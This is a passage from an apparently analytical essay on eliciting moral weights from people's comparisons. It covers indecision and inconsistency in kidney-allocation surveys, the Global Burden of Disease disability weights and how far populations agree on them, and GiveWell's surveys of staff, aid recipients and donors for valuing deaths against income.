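Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and tested how often models from two sessions by the same person made the same choice, across all possible pairs of patients. They agreed 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. This gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because each same-person model learned from a single session, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. A simulated participant who applied one fixed rule without error scored only 89% on the same-person test, so about half of the 20% disagreement comes from having too little data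 per session.

### A change of mind or just noise

Some changes may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that a person's decision rules differed more when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation between time and agreement was weak (−0.12). They then split participants at the median by how stable their answers were and by how stable their fitted decision rules were. The 147 people above the median on both relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while the 153 below it on both kept using many features and changed how much importance they gave to each.

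A person who looks at fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters, or may be tired. In the first case an analyst should prefer the later answers, and in the second the earlier ones. The analyst can't tell which it is from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons too. That seems worthwhile, at least for questions where someone's answer has changed. The experiment lasted about two weeks, so it doesn't show how much people's values change over years.

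People with unstable answers were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. A single model trained on everyone's answers did worse than the individual models for every group, including the most stable. This may partly reflect the use of GPT-2, an old language model, but it also fits the idea that much of the apparent noise in a pooled fit is lasting disagreement between people.

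### People who can't choose

Some of the wavering may come from people who don't have a preference to report. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people as they worked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One of them, torn between a patient with a dependant and a patient who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si reexamined the transcripts in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. They defined indecision broadly, counting hedging and self-correction as well as explicit statements of difficulty.

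A forced choice hides indecision. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 275 times out of 930. The table below compares ways of handling those answers. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry gap that each share would imply for a single pair.

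| Treatment of undecided people | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Share for the more popular patient | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force them to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% | 1.62 |
| Allow coin flips, then drop them | 581 | 74 | 89% | 2.06 |
| Allow coin flips, then split them evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% | 1.22 |

So the handling of undecided answers alone can change the gap by two-thirds. McElfresh and colleagues rejected the hypotheses that dropping or splitting the coin flips gives the same result as forcing a choice. Their test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent, but the differences are large.

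If the two groups were otherwise alike, we can also estimate how undecided people vote when they have to choose. About 71% of the coin flips in the second row would have to become votes for the more popular patient to bring that patient's share to 83%. Undecided people therefore seem to lean the same way as everyone else, though less strongly (71%, compared with 89% of decided votes), so a coin flip in this experiment didn't simply mean that the two patients were equal.

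Forcing undecided people to choose can also change the winner. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 in a forced choice. When the same 16 people may say that they are undecided, Y leads by 5 votes to 4, and the other 7 are undecided.

Forced choices can make trivial differences look important. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they had that option. A Bradley–Terry fit to the forced answers would put a large gap between these patients, as with the 60- and 61-minute headaches, although most people apparently thought one drink a week should not decide who gets a kidney.

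In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues investigated why people are undecided. They gave 132 people 40 comparisons each, with the option of flipping a coin, and dropped the 26 who never used it. For each of the others, they tested several explanations, such as that people flip a coin when the patients are too similar, or when both seem very deserving. Similarity fitted best for 29 people and high merit on both sides for 22, but a flexible neural network that offers no explanation fitted best for 30. They fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, so this is weak evidence about any individual, but it is enough to doubt that "undecided" means the same thing to everyone.

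### Values that single comparisons can't express

Flanigan and Si describe a deeper problem that arises even when people answer every question firmly. Some values concern the whole pattern of decisions, so they don't favour either option in a single case. Examples are proportionality (each group should get its due share) and egalitarianism (nobody should end up with too little).

Suppose a charity has two equal grants, and each can go to village A or village B. A respondent mainly wants both villages to get something, but she slightly prefers A because she has family there. A survey asks her where the first grant should go. Fairness favours A if the second grant goes to B, and B if it goes to A. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, the fairness considerations cancel out, and she chooses A because of her family. She gives the same answer for the second grant. A scale fitted to her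 answers would give both grants to A.

By her own standards, that is a terrible result. Suppose fairness makes up 90% of what she cares about, and scores 1 if each village gets a grant and 0 otherwise. The other 10% is the share of the grants that goes to A. Giving one grant to each village then scores 0.95, and giving both to A scores 0.1. Yet she would give the same answers if she cared only about her family, and Flanigan and Si prove that when a value cancels out in this way, no number of such comparisons can show how much it matters to her.

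A similar distortion can occur when the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose another respondent wants 55% of the money to go to A and 45% to B. He thinks leaving A with nothing is slightly worse than leaving B with nothing, so he favours A when he considers each grant on its own. The fitted rule then gives A everything, although an even split is much closer to what he wants.

These results depend on what people assume about the other decisions. A real respondent might assume that B will get the other grant, and surveyors can avoid this problem by saying where it goes or by asking about the two grants together. But a scale of moral weights still can't represent views about fair shares, because it gives each outcome one number and adds the numbers up, so a grant to A is worth the same whether or not A already has one. A funder who wants to respect those views needs to ask about them separately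 and treat them as a limit on how to spend the money.

### How an undecided answer can save questions

Letting people say that they can't choose can make a survey shorter. Suppose a respondent's weight for a child's death is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 doublings of consumption, and she can't choose when two options are within 20% of each other in value. A surveyor asks her to compare a death with 100 doublings. If she has to choose and picks the death as more important, her weight could still be anywhere from 100 to 1,000. If she says that she can't choose, it must be between about 83 and 120. After the forced answer, the surveyor would need about three more well-chosen questions to get that close, even if the respondent made no mistakes.

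Flanigan and Si tested the effect of letting people report indecision, using simulated people who cared about five features to different degrees. A program chose the most informative question at each step, then estimated the weights on the features, which add up to 1. With moderate indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100 if people could report being undecided. After 100 questions, the error was still 0.16 when people had to choose, even though their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and 0.34 when the program dropped the undecided answers. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference, so one "I can't choose" button would be enough. Nobody had to specify in advance how close two options must be for someone to be undecided, because the program could estimate this as it went.

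The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise. Real people might press the button to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. McElfresh and colleagues' results also suggest that some people are undecided about options that aren't close in value, which would make the program's conclusion wrong. At the highest levels of indecision in the simulations, the perfect forced choices did better. Repeating the test with real people would be useful, since even half the saving would make longer lists of outcomes practical.

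### Do people's ratios multiply?

Ratio comparisons allow a stricter test, because a respondent's answers should multiply. If someone values A at twice B and B at three times C, they should value A at six times C. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes a web tool, built by Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, that asks how many times more valuable one item is than another. It uses GiveWell's outcomes by default, but people can enter any list. The tool chooses pairs with a standard sorting method, which keeps the number of questions manageable and prevents circular rankings, but the ratios can still contradict each other.

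Six researchers in the effective altruism movement used the tool to value 15 documents, ranging from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory. Each spent one to two hours on the task, as Sempere reports in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. The table shows contradictions from two of them and one from Sempere's demonstration of the tool.

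| Who answered | Ratio from a chain of comparisons | Ratio by another route | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's demonstration | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 times |
| Misha Yagudin | 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 | 33 | 12 times |
| Gavin Leech | 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 times |

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher valued the top document about 130,000 times as much as the bottom one, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude. Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined estimates as a unit of research value, but became more sceptical after seeing the results.

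Moss's reanalysis is less discouraging in some ways. It found agreement of 0.70 between the six researchers, where 1 is perfect, and 0.40 to 0.91 between individual pairs. Agreement can be this high despite the huge disagreements above because the measure compares logarithms, and the documents differ so much in value that two researchers can be a factor of 100 apart on one of them and still broadly agree about the whole list.

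Sempere had described Leech as generally consistent because he was trying to be, but Moss estimated Leech's typical error at a factor of about nine. Excluding four outliers reduced it to 2.4, in line with the rest of the group. A surveyor could show people such contradictory answers and ask which one they meant.

The uncertainty remains large even after combining all six researchers' estimates. Moss's 95% interval for Shannon's paper runs from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference document. If the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of people, it would take nearly 400 such researchers to bring its ends within a factor of two of each other.

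It's unclear how far this applies to moral weights. The value of a document depends on facts that the researchers could only guess, such as how soon someone else would have invented information theory. Some researchers were also unsure what "value" meant. People may find it easier to compare a broken leg with a migraine. But a question about hens and children also combines uncertain facts with a vague concept, so the answers may well contain similar contradictions.

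### Comparisons and direct labels

A survey could ask people to label each item separately, for example as "seriously bad" or "not seriously bad", and use the majority label instead of asking for comparisons. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches, using toxic internet comments as the main example. It turned the comparisons into scores with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. After each comparison, Elo moves points from the losing item to the winning one, and moves more points if the result was unexpected.

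The main advantage of comparisons is that they avoid the effect of differences in people's thresholds. Two people may agree that a year in a battery cage is worse than a broken leg, even if only one of them is willing to call either "seriously bad". The disadvantage is that comparisons alone can't show whether either harm is serious, because they have no zero point.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested comparisons against majority labels, mostly on simulated raters. Under most conditions, comparisons classified items more accurately and were less affected by raters who answered at random. A majority vote discards the minority's labels, so an item that 51% of raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all of them call toxic. Majority voting can also amplify prejudice. If raters tend to mark down comments that mention race, both methods reflect that prejudice, but a majority vote can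 turn a slight bias in the ratings into the same label that a unanimous vote would give.

The simulation's design favored comparisons in two ways. It assumed that raters' perceptions of an item cluster around one average, so there were no opposing camps like those in surveys about animals. It also tested comparisons against a majority vote on labels, which discards much of the information that averaging the labels, or asking for ratings on a scale, would keep.

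### Which errors average out

Random errors in ratio answers mostly cancel when the analyst averages their logarithms. If 100 people have the same underlying ratio in mind and each is typically off by a factor of 2.5, their geometric mean will usually be within about 20% of it. If people have different ratios in mind, a larger sample gives a more precise average but doesn't reduce their disagreement.

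Random errors in binary answers don't average out with more respondents, because they pull the result towards an even split. Suppose 80% of people usually prefer A to B, but everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. The share for A is then 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 72%, and the Bradley–Terry gap falls from 1.39 to 0.92. People make these errors far more often on hard pairs than on easy ones, so the gaps don't all shrink by the same proportion, and hard pairs look closer than they should.

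If surveyors repeat some questions, they can estimate how often people slip and correct for it. Here, subtracting 0.14 from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.14 gives 80% again. But most of the variation is between people, so new respondents help more than repeating every question. With 52 people, the 95% interval would be about ±14 points if each answered once, and still about ±11 if each answered 20 times. Boerstler and colleagues warn that instability makes it hard to be sure which patient the group preferred when the split was 53 to 47, but even 20 answers per person would leave the interval too wide to tell.

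Adding more respondents doesn't correct errors that push most people in the same direction. For example, if people consider fewer features as they tire, a long survey will overstate the importance of the most prominent features. Shuffling the questions spreads this effect evenly over the list but doesn't remove it.

The way people resolve their indecision also affects the estimated weights. Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose while undecided. When these people picked at random, the weights were less accurate but not systematically biased. When they picked the option that most resembled themselves, the weights shifted towards their own traits in 35 of 40 runs. The loss from the resulting decisions averaged 2.6% of what was at stake, but reached 39% in the worst case. In a representative sample, some of these biases would offset each other, since old people would favour the old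 and parents would favour parents. A bias against animals such as hens would not be offset in this way, because no respondent resembles them.

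## Population surveys that weigh diseases against each other

The most developed scale built from the public's comparisons covers illness and injury. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people worldwide lose to each disease and injury, gives every condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). The weights come from comparisons made by more than 60,000 people, and researchers have run similar surveys in South Africa, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Together these surveys provide unusually good evidence on whether different populations agree about how conditions compare.

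Researchers use the weights to measure illness and early death in the same unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, while spending 30 years blind counts as about 6, because the weight of blindness is about 0.2. A funder who accepts these numbers should value preventing five years of blindness as much as saving one year of life.

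A panel of ten health experts rated 483 conditions for the 1996 study, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected to relying on such a small group of professionals. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the general public instead, as described in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). The weight of blindness fell from 0.60 in the previous set to 0.195, which cuts the estimated burden by two-thirds for the same number of blind people.

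### How blindness gets its weight

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 220 health states in plain words, usually leaving out the name of the disease because it can carry a stigma. For the household surveys, they kept only the 108 states that they could describe in 35 words or fewer and present as lifelong.

Respondents read about two hypothetical people, such as one who is blind and one with severe multiple sclerosis, and said which was healthier. A computer picked the pairs at random, and each person in the household surveys answered 15 questions. These surveys reached 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. Another 16,328 people took part on an open website.

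Salomon and colleagues pooled all 379,492 answers and fitted a probit regression, the usual way to fit the simplest Thurstone model. For each answer, the state the respondent called healthier gets 1, the other state gets −1, and every remaining state gets 0. The regression finds the scores that best predict the choices. As an example with invented percentages, suppose 80% of people call the blind person healthier than the one with severe multiple sclerosis, and 76% call someone with moderately impaired vision healthier than the blind person. Those percentages correspond to gaps of 0.84 and 0.71 standard deviations.

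One version of the web survey included population health equivalence questions, which compare lives saved with illnesses prevented, to give the scores a zero and a unit. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) later reused these questions in Europe and described them in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. Each question compared two health programmes. The first prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the second prevented 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 people from getting a nonfatal, lifelong condition. Respondents said which programme produced the greater health benefit. If they split evenly when the second programme prevents 5,000 cases of blindness, 5,000 cases count as much as 1,000 deaths, and the weight of blindness is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

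Only 30 states appeared in the equivalence questions, so the last step extends the result to the rest. Salomon and colleagues assumed that the log-odds of a weight *w*, or ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), are a linear function of the probit scores. If the equivalence answers put severe multiple sclerosis at 0.7 and blindness at 0.2, their log-odds are 0.85 and −1.39. These differ by 2.24 and the probit scores differ by 0.84, so one probit unit corresponds to 2.67 units of log-odds. Moderately impaired vision is 0.71 probit units milder than blindness, so its log-odds are −1.39 − 0.71 × 2.67 = −3.29, which gives a weight of 0.036. The published weight is 0.033. The real calculation fits one line to all 30 states, then averages over the variation between surveys, which raises low weights a little.

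The equivalence questions don't cover the milder conditions. The largest number of prevented cases in them, 10,000, corresponds to a weight of 0.1, but 101 of the 220 weights are lower than that and depend heavily on the assumed straight line. Secondary infertility (being unable to have another child) has a weight of 0.006, which implies that about 167,000 cases would balance 1,000 deaths, far more cases than in any question people answered.

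### What the description leaves out

Respondents can judge a condition only by what its description mentions. In 2010, treated paraplegia (a spinal cord injury below the neck) had a weight of 0.047, so it counted as a smaller loss of health than moderate hearing loss with ringing in the ears, at 0.058. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) reports that experts had given paraplegia a weight of 0.725 in 1996. The 2010 weight was low partly because the description did not mention incontinence.

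*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) revised 30 descriptions and combined all the answers from 2010 with those of the 30,660 Europeans. The weight of treated paraplegia rose to 0.296 once its description included incontinence, and the weight of complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once its description mentioned social isolation. Most other weights barely changed relative to each other. The correlation between the two editions was 0.992 for the states they shared, partly because both used the 2010 answers.

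The longer description of deafness isn't obviously better than the shorter one. Deafness isolates people less where others know sign language, so the higher weight may partly reflect how other people treat deaf people. But the lower weight leaves out isolation, which matters a great deal to many deaf people. Researchers can't use a survey to settle which effects belong in the description, and the choice changed the weight by a factor of more than six.

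The revision also tested whether duration matters. Some respondents imagined each condition lasting for the rest of a person's life, and others imagined it lasting one week. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.981. Salomon and colleagues took this as support for using the same weight for any duration and multiplying it by time. That seems reasonable, though the result would look the same if respondents had ignored the duration.

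### How far populations agree

For the 2010 study, Salomon and colleagues also fitted a separate probit scale to each survey and compared it with the pooled scale. The correlation was at least 0.9 for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These figures are slightly inflated because the pool includes each survey's own answers. Comparing two surveys directly is more informative. The Tanzanian survey and the web survey had a correlation of 0.89, even though 35% of the Tanzanian respondents had no schooling and 93% of the web respondents had higher education. Salomon and colleagues concluded that people have a "broadly shared set of common values for health losses".

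This is strong evidence that people with very different lives rank conditions similarly. It is weaker evidence about how much worse one condition is than another, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the gaps. It is no evidence about death, because the correlations compare probit scores and only website users answered the equivalence questions. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal outcomes. Nord criticized the study in the title of a 2013 paper for an "overstatement of international agreement".

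The distance between any illness and death on this scale therefore comes from the answers of visitors to one website, many of whom the researchers recruited through scientific journals, conferences and global-health networks. Later attempts to get it from other people mostly failed. In Europe, Haagsma and colleagues surveyed internet panels in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. When the number of prevented illnesses rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share of people who chose that programme rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. Many people were probably answering at random. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) had the same problem in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, where respondents split about evenly however severe the condition was.

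In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) asked people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, to choose between ten years with a condition and a shorter life without it. The resulting weights tended to be lower for the conditions that the paired comparisons ranked as worse, so the researchers could not use the weights.

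All three teams ended up borrowing from the 2010 study to place their results between 0 and 1. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) did not ask equivalence questions and used the 2013 weights to place theirs. Only *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) set the two ends of the scale with its own data, by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the states that people compared.

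| Survey | Respondents | Health states | Source of the 0-to-1 scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four European countries | 30,660 | 255 | Global weights of 2010 | 0.86 to 0.94 between countries |
| Cape Town | 677 | 51 | Global weights of 2010 | 0.44 with the global weights |
| South Korea | 5,916 | 256 | "Full health" and "being dead" | 0.80 with the global weights |
| Japan | 37,318 | 231 | Equivalence answers of 2010 | 0.88 with the global weights |
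| Netherlands | 3,994 | 210 | Global weights of 2013 | 0.94 with the European weights |

(The Japanese and Dutch figures are rank correlations.)

Surveys that take their scale from the global weights can't confirm that those weights are the right size, but they can still reveal disagreement. In the Japanese survey, 55 of the 226 weights that Nomura and colleagues could compare differed from the 2013 global weights by more than a factor of two, despite the correlation of 0.88. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan, about 13 times its global weight of 0.006. Injuries and the loss of sight or hearing generally weighed more in Japan, while mental disorders generally weighed less.

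Differences of this size can change a funding decision. On the global scale, severe depression (0.658) is 3.5 times as bad as blindness (0.187). On the Japanese scale (0.533 and 0.427), it is only 1.2 times as bad. If a programme can prevent either one year of severe depression or two years of blindness for the same money, preventing depression does more good under the global weights, but preventing blindness does more good under the Japanese weights.

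Some of the Japanese differences are probably errors. A moderate infection had a higher weight (0.424) than a severe one (0.242), and three other conditions had similar reversals, which suggests that some descriptions were confusing. But misunderstandings alone would not easily explain why sensory loss weighed more and mental disorders less. Salomon and Vos, who led the 2010 study, also co-wrote the Japanese paper, which reports "considerable disagreement" with the global weights.

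The Korean survey is an even clearer example of how little one can infer about magnitudes from a correlation. Ock and colleagues questioned 2,728 people face to face and 3,188 online. They turned the probit scores into predicted probabilities of choice, then rescaled these so that full health was 0 and being dead was 1. Blindness had a weight of 0.708, compared with 0.195 in the 2010 study, and complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.669, compared with 0.033. Of the 220 states in both studies, 30% had a weight below 0.4 in the Korean survey, compared with 85.5% on the global scale.

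Putting death on the list fixes the ends of the scale, but the distances along it still reflect how often respondents agree. The result therefore doesn't mean that Koreans think blindness is 71% as bad as death. The zero is also doubtful, because an item describing a person with no problems on any of the five questions in a standard health questionnaire had a weight of 0.116 instead of 0.

Ock and colleagues also used equivalence questions to place the same comparisons on the scale. The weight for blindness then fell to 0.371, but all 220 shared states ended up between 0.2 and 0.5. Mild anaemia, at 0.236, was more than half as bad as an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck, at 0.421. Few people would accept that on reflection. But this set's correlation with the global weights (0.80) was almost exactly the same as the first set's, so a funder could not use it to choose between them.

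The weakest agreement comes from Cape Town. In Lavender Hill, an untreated forearm fracture had a weight of 0.488, compared with 0.043 on the global scale, and ear pain had 0.486, compared with 0.013. The fracture weight may be sensible where someone can lose a job because of a badly healed arm. But the same respondents ranked blindness as milder than moderately impaired vision, and severe intellectual disability as the mildest of all 51 states. The interviews were in English, although some respondents spoke Afrikaans at home. Neethling and colleagues suspect that respondents did not understand some descriptions well, so the correlation of 0.44 probably overstates how much their values differ from other people's.

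People's inconsistency also lowers the correlations. When Haagsma and colleagues repeated a pair at the end of the European survey, about three-quarters of people gave the same answer again, and the Japanese and Dutch figures were similar. If everyone slips equally often on every pair, about 15% of answers differ from the person's usual answer, which is within the range Keswani and colleagues found for choices about kidney patients. If respondents in one country slip more often than those in another, their scales will differ even if their values are the same.

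In the Dutch survey, the rank correlation between groups of different age, sex, education or health was above 0.95, and the correlation with the European weights was 0.94. Haagsma and Charalampous nevertheless found that 76 of the 140 weights they compared fell outside the European 95% intervals, and concluded that Dutch preferences differ from those of other Europeans. By contrast, 141 of 172 European weights had fallen inside the intervals of the 2010 study. Much of this difference comes from the width of the intervals. For metastatic cancer, the 2010 interval runs from 0.330 to 0.643 and the European one from 0.317 to 0.417, so the Dutch weight of 0.473 is inside the first but outside the second.

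Salomon and colleagues reasonably reply to critics that the older studies showing larger differences between countries often relied on small groups of experts or other selected informants, whose individual quirks could look like national differences. Large samples of ordinary people reduce that problem, and people with little schooling can answer a question about who is healthier. This supports the claim that populations broadly agree on which conditions are more severe. The sizes of the weights are much less certain, and the surveys have hardly tested whether populations agree on the trade-off between illness and death.

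### Healthier, better off and morally worse

Salomon and colleagues asked who is healthier because they wanted to measure the loss of health, not the loss of welfare, which also depends on a person's circumstances. The same injury can do much more damage to someone's life in a country without disability insurance, for example. The researchers therefore expected judgements about health to be more universal. That is plausible, but it also means that agreement about health is not evidence of agreement about welfare, let alone about what is morally worse.

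For some conditions, the difference is large. Primary infertility had a weight of 0.011 in 2010, although many people would give up far more than 1% of their remaining years to have a child. Profound intellectual disability had a weight of 0.157, lower than the 0.269 for acute low back pain. Haagsma and colleagues found a similar order in Europe and suggest that respondents may not think of some states as "being ill". A person who never learns to speak may be in good physical health, so respondents who said so were answering the question correctly.

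Respondents' moral judgements can also affect the weights in ways the researchers didn't want. Dependence on heroin and other opioids had a weight of 0.641, close to the 0.655 for severe depression. The descriptions of drug dependence, unlike most of the others, named the cause of the problem, and Salomon and colleagues suspect that disapproval of drug use made some respondents rate these states as less healthy.

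The equivalence questions are closer to a funder's problem, because they compare programmes and numbers of people. But here, too, respondents judge which programme did more for the population's health. Someone could answer that preventing 10,000 cases of blindness did more for health than preventing 1,000 deaths, and still believe that preventing the deaths should take priority. The comparison also leaves out grief and lost income, which helps explain why GiveWell does not rely on disability weights alone. A funder who uses disability weights as moral weights has to assume that equal losses of health matter equally, whatever else they do to people's lives.

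Researchers still use these surveys and sometimes combine their results to value conditions that nobody compared. In *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues (2025) needed weights for autism at six levels of intellectual disability. They multiplied the fractions of full health that remain with each condition. Autism without intellectual disability has a weight of 0.169, which leaves 0.831 of full health, and profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.200, which leaves 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.831 × 0.8 = 0.665, so the combined weight is about 0.335, close to the published 0.336.

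Santomauro and colleagues apply the same weights in all 204 countries and territories they cover. They estimate that 61.8 million people were autistic in 2021 and that autism caused the loss of 11.5 million years of healthy life that year. They attribute no deaths to autism, so the whole total depends on the disability weights. Some of the loss may come from isolation and difficulty finding work, which other people could reduce without changing an autistic person's health.

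## Surveys of donors and aid recipients

GiveWell can't use the disease surveys to compare malaria medicine with cash transfers, because none of them asked about income. Over the years it has instead asked its own staff, people living in extreme poverty and its donors, and the three groups gave quite different answers.

### From staff medians to a survey of recipients

In 2008 GiveWell hoped to find the best charities under several definitions of value and let donors choose between them. Later it asked all its staff for their own moral weights, ran its cost-effectiveness models with each person's set, and took the median of the results. By early 2019 this method gave preventing a child's death a weight of 48 and preventing an adult's death a weight of 85, on a scale where doubling one person's consumption for a year is 1.

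GiveWell (2020) says it gave up this method because it had few staff, some had thought much harder about their weights than others, and charities couldn't predict when staff changes at GiveWell would make them look better or worse. Staff also knew little about the lives of the people their grants affected.

GiveWell knew of no study that had asked people in sub-Saharan Africa how they would trade money against the risk of death, so it paid IDinsight to run one. Between May and September 2019, surveyors interviewed 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya, whose annual consumption averaged about $297. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main methods.

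The first was contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something. Respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, they said they would pay $204, in instalments, to protect a child under five. It takes 200 such reductions to prevent one death, so this implies a value of about $40,800 per child. IDinsight divided that by $286, the yearly consumption of a typical recipient of cash from the charity GiveDirectly, and got 143 doublings of yearly consumption.

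The second method was a choice experiment about programmes for the whole community. In one question, Programme A saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five families, while Programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. Surveyors then increased the number of families to find out when people would switch to the programme with more cash. This method implied a value of $91,049 per child saved, or 318 doublings.

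| Source | Death of a child under 5 | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, early 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Contingent valuation | 143 | 118 |
| Choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's weights from November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

Both methods put young children above older people, the reverse of the staff's order. *Save a life or receive cash* reports that the same pattern appeared with every method IDinsight tried in 2018 and 2019, so this is probably the survey's most reliable result. The finer detail is much less reliable. Respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds, and some estimates implied that people over 40 had negative value.

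The size of the weights is also uncertain. In pilot interviews, IDinsight (2019) had valued a young child's life at $28,486, less than a third of the later figure from the choice experiment. Some of the gap between the two main methods may arise because the first asked people to spend their own money, while the second asked them to direct a donor's money and so led them to answer more like Nyborg's "politicians" than her consumers.

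Contingent valuation also requires people to understand small probabilities. Only 34% of respondents said at first that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk, although 92% answered correctly after one or two explanations. In an early field test, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it, so the implied value of a life fell to about a fifteenth of its earlier level. A surveyor could get almost any weight within that range by choosing the size of the risk, and IDinsight chose 5 in 1,000 mainly to match earlier studies.

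GiveWell responded by raising its weights to 100 for all deaths. It picked a round number to show how imprecise the weights were, and treated all ages equally because many people would find that reasonable. It raised the weights because of the survey and some separate arguments for valuing health more highly, but 100 is lower than all four survey estimates in the table. The weight of a child's death still more than doubled, but GiveWell reported no major effect on how it divided money among charities that year.

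### The donors' share

A single weight for every age was too crude for programmes that mostly save infants, so in 2020 GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on how they would choose between saving people of different ages. It did not ask them to compare deaths with income.

GiveWell then built a curve of values by age from three sources:

- The donors' answers got 60% of the weight.
- Years of life lost, which value a death by how much longer the person could have expected to live, got 30%. GiveWell used them partly because health researchers do, and partly as a stand-in for the IDinsight survey, whose own results by age were too jagged.
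- One staff member, James Snowden, got 10%. His 2018 weights were close to the staff median and covered all the ages.

As an invented example, suppose that on a common scale the donors value a newborn at 55, a calculation based on years of life lost gives 110, and Snowden says 70. The combined value is 0.6 × 55 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.1 × 70 = 73.

Finally, GiveWell put the curve on the same scale as consumption. It averaged the values over the ages at which people die of malaria, once for children under five and once for everyone else, and scaled the curve so that the mean of the two averages was 100. Preventing a malaria death then counted as 116.9 doublings of consumption for a child under five and 83.1 for anyone older. A year later, new data on the ages of malaria victims changed these figures to 116.3 and 73.2, although GiveWell had not changed its value for any age.

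The rankings hardly changed. Three charities that mainly prevent young children's deaths (the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium and Helen Keller International) came out 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to GiveDirectly. The results for charities that treat intestinal worms stayed almost the same.

Critics still objected to the donors' share. The 70 donors were not many more than the number of staff GiveWell could have asked, and they knew less about the programmes than the staff did and less about poverty than the recipients did. They had also chosen to give through GiveWell, presumably in part because they agreed with it. The few donors GiveWell had asked about moral weights in earlier years had typically preferred to defer to its conclusions.

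GiveWell says it gave the donors 60% of the weight mainly because it found their curve the most plausible. If staff pick the source whose answers look right to them, their judgement is still deciding the outcome, and the 10% for Snowden understates their influence.

I would not want to defend the procedure, but the objections matter less for the results than one might expect.

The donors' curve closely resembled Snowden's and was broadly similar to the curve for years of life lost, so other percentages would have produced much the same weights. The donors also had no influence on the trade-off between lives and income, which affects GiveWell's grants far more than the age curve does.

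Leaving out the recipients is harder to excuse. Years of life lost come from life tables, so nobody in Ghana or Kenya contributed directly to GiveWell's curve. The value of preventing a stillbirth, 33.4, comes from the donors alone. Most of them were men, and GiveWell acknowledges that it had too few women's answers to know whether women would have answered differently. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has also decided to align its own valuation of deaths with GiveWell's.

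### People who never switch

In the 2019 choice experiment, 54% of respondents switched from saving lives to cash at some point, and 8% chose cash every time. The remaining 38% were never-switchers, who kept choosing to save children's lives even when the other programme offered $10 million in cash. At $286 per doubling, $10 million is about 35,000 doublings.

About half of those who switched did so at $30,000 or less per life, or roughly 105 doublings. These few figures are enough to show how much depends on the analyst:

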